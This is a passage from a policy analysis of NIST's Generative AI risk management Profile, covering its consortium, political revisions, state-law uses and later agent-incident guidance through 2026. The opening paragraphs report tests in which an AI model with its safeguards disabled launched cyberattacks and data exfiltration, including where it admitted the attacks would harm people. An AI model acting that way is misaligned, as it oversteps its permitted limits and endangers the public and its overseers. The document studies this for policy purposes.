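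UK AISI found no real-world harm. It had deliberately given the model internet access and disabled its cyber safeguards, so nine in 43 does not estimate how often the model would do this in ordinary use. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence. It recreated the test in simulation and found that the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar results. NIST had promised to add risks as evidence for them emerged, and misalignment now meets that standard.

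One existing action, MP-2.2-002, comes close to addressing the problem. It suggests observing how a system interacts with external networks. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that UK AISI discovered the July incident in much this way, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. But a security team could easily overlook the action, because NIST tagged it only for information integrity and directed attention particularly to cases where "content provenance might be compromised".

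Three other actions still bear on severe risks:

- GV-1.3-003 suggests that developers prepare a test plan and a response policy before they build highly capable models, and test periodically for dangerous capabilities in weapons and cyberattack.
- GV-1.3-007 calls for a plan to halt the development or deployment of a system that poses an unacceptable risk.
- GV-2.1-005 recommends protection for whistleblowers who reasonably believe that their organisation is breaking the law or endangering the public.

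A developer that followed all three would be better prepared for a misaligned model, even though NIST wrote them with other dangers in mind. The whistleblower protection covers reports that the organisation has broken the law or already caused harm. It covers reports of a risk to public safety only if the risk is "specific and empirically well-substantiated", so it might not protect an employee who warned of a danger before anyone had demonstrated it.

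## What became of the group and the Profile up to December 2026

NIST does not seem to have formally closed the working group. From early 2024 NIST ran similar work through the AI Safety Institute Consortium, whose members are organisations rather than individual volunteers. NIST kept the Profile on its website, although President Trump revoked the order that had required the document and the White House then asked for changes to the underlying Framework.

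### From volunteers to a consortium

NIST presented its plans for the consortium to possible members in late 2023, while the working group was still active. In its slides, *A USAISI Workshop*, NIST described the approach as "driven from experiences with" the working group. It did not explain what those experiences were, but it changed the terms of membership considerably.

| | Working group | Consortium |
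|---|---|---|
| Who could join | Anyone interested | Organisations with relevant technical skills |
| How they joined | An online form | A letter of interest, then a research agreement |
| Size | More than 2,500 people | More than 290 organisations by December 2024 |
| List of members | None in NIST's announcement or the Profile | Published at the launch |

Every member signs the same agreement, a Cooperative Research and Development Agreement, under which a federal laboratory and an outside party do research together. This made it harder for independent researchers to take part, though some people joined through a member organisation. The LF AI & Data Foundation, which supports open-source AI projects, reported that people from its Generative AI Commons community had joined all five of the consortium's working groups. But the public could see which organisations were advising NIST, because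 NIST put the full member list online in February 2024.

NIST proposed four subjects for the consortium's groups: generative AI, synthetic content, the evaluation of AI capabilities, and society and technology. By the end of 2024 the consortium was working on generative AI risk management, synthetic content, evaluations, red-teaming, and model safety and security. Society and technology, which was meant to include putting the Framework into practice, was no longer a separate area.

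### The reporting template

The consortium's main contribution to the Profile was a voluntary template for organisations to report data and analysis on how they manage risk in a common format. Members presented it at their first in-person meeting, at the University of Maryland in December 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting*, they reported "key findings" on how organisations could use it. NIST does not describe the findings or name anyone who tried the template, so its account is evidence that the consortium worked on the template but not that the template was practical.

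The template could have provided the standard form for documentation that the Profile lacks. When the working group began, Tabassi wanted a common format for reporting test results. The Profile recommends plenty of documentation, but without a standard form, two companies that follow the same action may keep records that nobody can compare. If many organisations had completed the template, NIST could also have learned which of the 212 suggested actions they used.

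In May 2026, NIST renamed the body the NIST AI Consortium and invited new members. NIST said the consortium would keep some of its earlier work but concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption, including the adoption of American AI. The descriptions of its six new task groups don't mention the Profile or the template. The closest match is a group writing standard templates to document datasets, models, systems and tests. These templates would describe a product and how its maker tested it, whereas the 2024 template covered how an organisation manages its risks.

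Another task group is preparing "zero drafts", early versions of standards that NIST will give to private standards bodies. Those bodies can amend a draft and vote on it, so objectors there would have more power than the working group's volunteers had.

### The end of Biden's order

Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, now marks the order as "defunct" in its entry, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. On 23 January, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which told agencies to review what they had done under Biden's order and suspend or change anything that conflicted with the new policy.

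The revocation did not withdraw the Profile. NIST had met its deadline six months earlier, and its authority to publish guidance on AI risk comes from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which a president cannot revoke. But the Profile lost political backing. Anyone who wanted NIST to extend it, for example by adding misalignment, could no longer cite a presidential order that made generative AI guidance a priority.

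NIST was slow to change its own descriptions of the Profile. In January 2025, its *AI Risk Management Framework* web page still said that NIST had developed the Profile partly to fulfil the 2023 order. By June 2026, NIST had removed that explanation but left the rest of the description almost unchanged. It was slower to change the Profile's publication page, where in December 2025 it still described the document as "pursuant to President Biden's Executive Order".

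### The instruction to revise the Framework

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. The plan's section on free speech, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), recommends that NIST revise the Framework to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change." The plan argues that AI will shape how people learn, work and consume media, so government policy should not interfere with free expression. It also says that the AI federal agencies buy should reflect truth "rather than social engineering agendas".

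The recommendation names the Framework and not the Profile. But its three terms correspond to three of the Profile's 12 risks:

| Term in the Action Plan | Nearest risk in the Profile | Suggested actions |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | Information Integrity | 73 |
| Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion | Harmful Bias or Homogenization | 57 |
| Climate change | Environmental Impacts | 4 |

An action can carry several tags, so between 73 and 134 of the 212 actions are tagged with at least one of the three risks. How many of these NIST would have to change depends on how it reads the word "references". If NIST reads it narrowly, it could delete a few phrases, since advice on watermarks or metadata, for example, makes sense without any mention of misinformation. If NIST reads it broadly, it would also remove the subjects themselves and lose most of its advice on discriminatory output.

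The match is also looser for bias than for the other two. Diversity, equity and inclusion usually refers to policies on hiring and the treatment of staff, and the Framework uses the phrase in that sense in Govern 3, which covers the people who manage AI risk. The Profile's bias category mostly concerns how a system performs. For example, if a hospital's model makes more mistakes in the records of patients who speak Spanish, that is an accuracy problem regardless of the hospital's views on diversity policy.

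The administration has a reasonable point about misinformation. Someone has to decide what counts as false, and a government agency that encourages companies to suppress false content may end up discouraging lawful opinions. The argument against the change is that an organisation cannot manage a harm that its guidance doesn't mention. Oduro made a similar argument in 2024, when NIST cut actions on harmful bias from the draft to shorten it. Removing the subject for political reasons would be harder to reverse. NIST may best address both concerns by keeping the tests for measurable errors, such as unequal error rates, and dropping advice that depends on judging political claims.

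In June 2026, NIST added a line to its main page on the Framework saying that version 1.0 "is being revised". In August, it wrote on its AI Resource Center website that a new version was in progress. Neither notice gives a date or describes the changes. White House officials had expected to carry out the AI Action Plan's policies within six to twelve months, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*, so the revision was late by August. NIST does not appear to have published a revised Framework or Profile by early December 2026.

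Some of the language survives elsewhere at NIST. One of the consortium's six task groups, run with the intelligence community's research agency IARPA, is called Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations. NIST lists misinformation first among the problems the group will study. This suggests NIST is still free to research these subjects, at least when the aim is to make AI reliable for intelligence analysts.

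A new Framework could disrupt the Profile even if NIST doesn't change the Profile itself, because the suggested actions depend on the Framework's subcategories. If NIST deleted Measure 2.12, which covers environmental impact, the Profile's four environmental actions would refer to a subcategory that no longer existed. NIST would then have to update the Profile or leave readers to work with two versions of the Framework.

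### How voluntary guidance gains legal weight

NIST cannot make anyone follow the Profile, but Texas law gives companies a legal benefit for doing so. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, prohibits, among other things, developing or deploying an AI system with the intention of discriminating unlawfully or inciting people to harm themselves. The state attorney general enforces it. A company has a defence if it discovers a violation through its own internal review and "substantially complies" with the most recent version of the Profile, which the act names, or with another recognised framework for managing AI risk.

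To use this defence, the company must therefore have found the problem itself as well as complied. It is unclear what substantial compliance means for a text whose actions are all optional. A chatbot company would probably still qualify if it skipped the four environmental actions, but probably not if it had never tested its model. Between those extremes, a court would have to decide how many actions are enough and which ones matter most.

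Because the Texas law refers to the "most recent version" of the Profile, a company in Texas could rely on a shorter text in its defence if NIST removed the actions on bias, even though the Texas legislature had not voted on the change. A White House instruction to a federal agency could therefore alter the standard a company has to meet under state law.

Colorado took a different approach in its 2024 AI act, which targeted discrimination by systems that make important decisions, such as who gets a job or a loan. The act required organisations using such systems to have a risk management programme, and it named the Framework as one of the standards for judging whether the programme was reasonable. It also offered a defence to a company that found and corrected a violation while following the Framework. The act did not name the Profile. Lawmakers postponed the act in 2025, before it took effect,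 so the 2024 wording shows how a state can use NIST's work but may not match what companies in Colorado must do now.

Federal policy could weaken such laws. On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an order that set up a task force to challenge state AI regulations in court, according to AGORA's *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It also restricts some federal funding, including broadband money, for states whose AI laws conflict with a proposed national framework. The order does not itself repeal state laws, but a court could strike one down, along with any defence in it based on the Profile.

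A public agency could also write the Profile into a contract, so that the supplier would have to follow it or risk losing the work. The July 2025 order on procurement used a different standard. According to Akin Gump, it allows federal agencies to buy only language models that prioritise accuracy, objectivity and ideological neutrality. A supplier could use the Profile's actions on confabulation to support a claim of accuracy, but NIST did not design any of the Profile's 12 risks to measure ideological neutrality.

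Courts may also give the Profile weight even if no statute requires it. In a negligence case, a judge or jury decides whether a company took reasonable care, and published guidance from a government agency is useful evidence of what careful companies do. This evidence can help or hurt a company. For example, a patient harmed by a hospital's chatbot could argue that NIST had described the danger in 2024 and suggested steps that the hospital never took.

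### Evidence of adoption and effect

There is good evidence that people use the Profile as a reference. In March 2026, the Secure Controls Framework, a catalogue of security and privacy controls, published *NIST IR 8477-Based Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026). The 12-page document links parts of the Profile to controls in the catalogue. It uses a NIST method that records how each element of one document relates to an element of another, such as whether the two are equal, one contains the other, or they only partly overlap. A company that uses the catalogue can see which parts of the Profile its existing controls may cover.

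Teachers and researchers have also used the Profile. Open Casebook's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in AI Compliance* reprints an abridged version for law students, and the 2025 risk management profile for general-purpose AI recommends some of the Profile's actions to developers. But none of these uses shows that an organisation changed its behaviour. A mapping, for example, compares the wording of two documents, and a company can complete one without running any tests.

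Evidence of reduced harm is much harder to find. No published study seems to compare AI incidents at organisations that follow the Profile with incidents at similar organisations that don't. Such a study would be difficult, partly because serious incidents are rare. If 4% of organisations had one in a given year and following the Profile halved that rate, researchers would need about 1,140 organisations in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If they studied the consortium's 290 members and half followed the Profile, they could expect about three incidents in that half and six in the other, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

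The comparison could also mislead. Large companies with experienced compliance staff are more likely to adopt the Profile, and they might have fewer incidents even without it. But the Profile encourages organisations to keep logs and record failures, so those that follow it may report more incidents because they notice more.

Testing individual actions would be more practical. Researchers could give some teams in a company a fixed error threshold before they tested a model and let other teams choose one after testing, then compare how many faulty systems each group approved. This would at least show whether a central piece of NIST's advice changes decisions.

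### NIST's later guidance

NIST has added to the Profile without replacing it. In April 2026, *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) proposed another profile of the Framework, for critical infrastructure such as power and water. It would cover AI in industrial control systems as well as in ordinary computing, and guide operators towards suitable risk management practices. Although the volunteer group has not carried over to this work, some of its expertise has, since Martin Stanley was one of the group's leads and one of the Profile's eight authors.

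The newest documents have unfamiliar titles because on 29 September 2026 Trump ordered the government to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The next day NIST updated its main topic page on AI, now called *Super intelligence*, which still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name. A NIST document with "SI" in its title is therefore not necessarily about machines that surpass humans.

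Much of the later work concerns agents, which the Profile barely covers. In October 2026, NIST and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, working with the National Security Agency, published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of highly capable agents. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026) describes the practices as intended for agents that work on long tasks with little supervision, especially unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards. UK AISI's July test involved a model with reduced safeguards. The Profile's advice on incidents, by contrast, mostly assumes that a system is already in use.

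In November, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on AI agents and ways to limit the damage, open for comment until 18 December. It covers people attacking an agent, so it does not fill the gap on misalignment, where the agent itself causes the harm.

NIST has also returned to incident management, one of the working group's four themes. More than 400 people attended a workshop on it in May 2026, prompted by the same AI Action Plan that asked NIST to remove subjects from the Framework. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) summarises the resulting report, which covers cyberattacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. Future tasks include updating NIST's general guidance on cybersecurity incidents, improving how organisations share information, and deciding which duties fall to developers, deployers and users. NIST had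 asked the public about disclosure and the division of responsibility in December 2023, so progress on both has been slow.

### The White House accord

A separate set of commitments now covers the most capable models. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. On 3 December they agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the commitments are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish their work.

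The standards do not appear to draw on the Profile. Neither Stan nor the Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, mentions NIST, and the officials Stan names at the meeting came from other parts of the government. The White House also wants controls that monitor whether models are aligned and "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", whereas NIST left misalignment out of the Profile. NIST's October practices for agents would be a more useful starting point.

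The companies could still use parts of the Profile, such as its advice on planning to halt a dangerous system or on watching how a model interacts with external networks. But the accord calls for internal standards, which suggests each company will write its own. As with the Profile, one company's standards could then be much weaker than another's.
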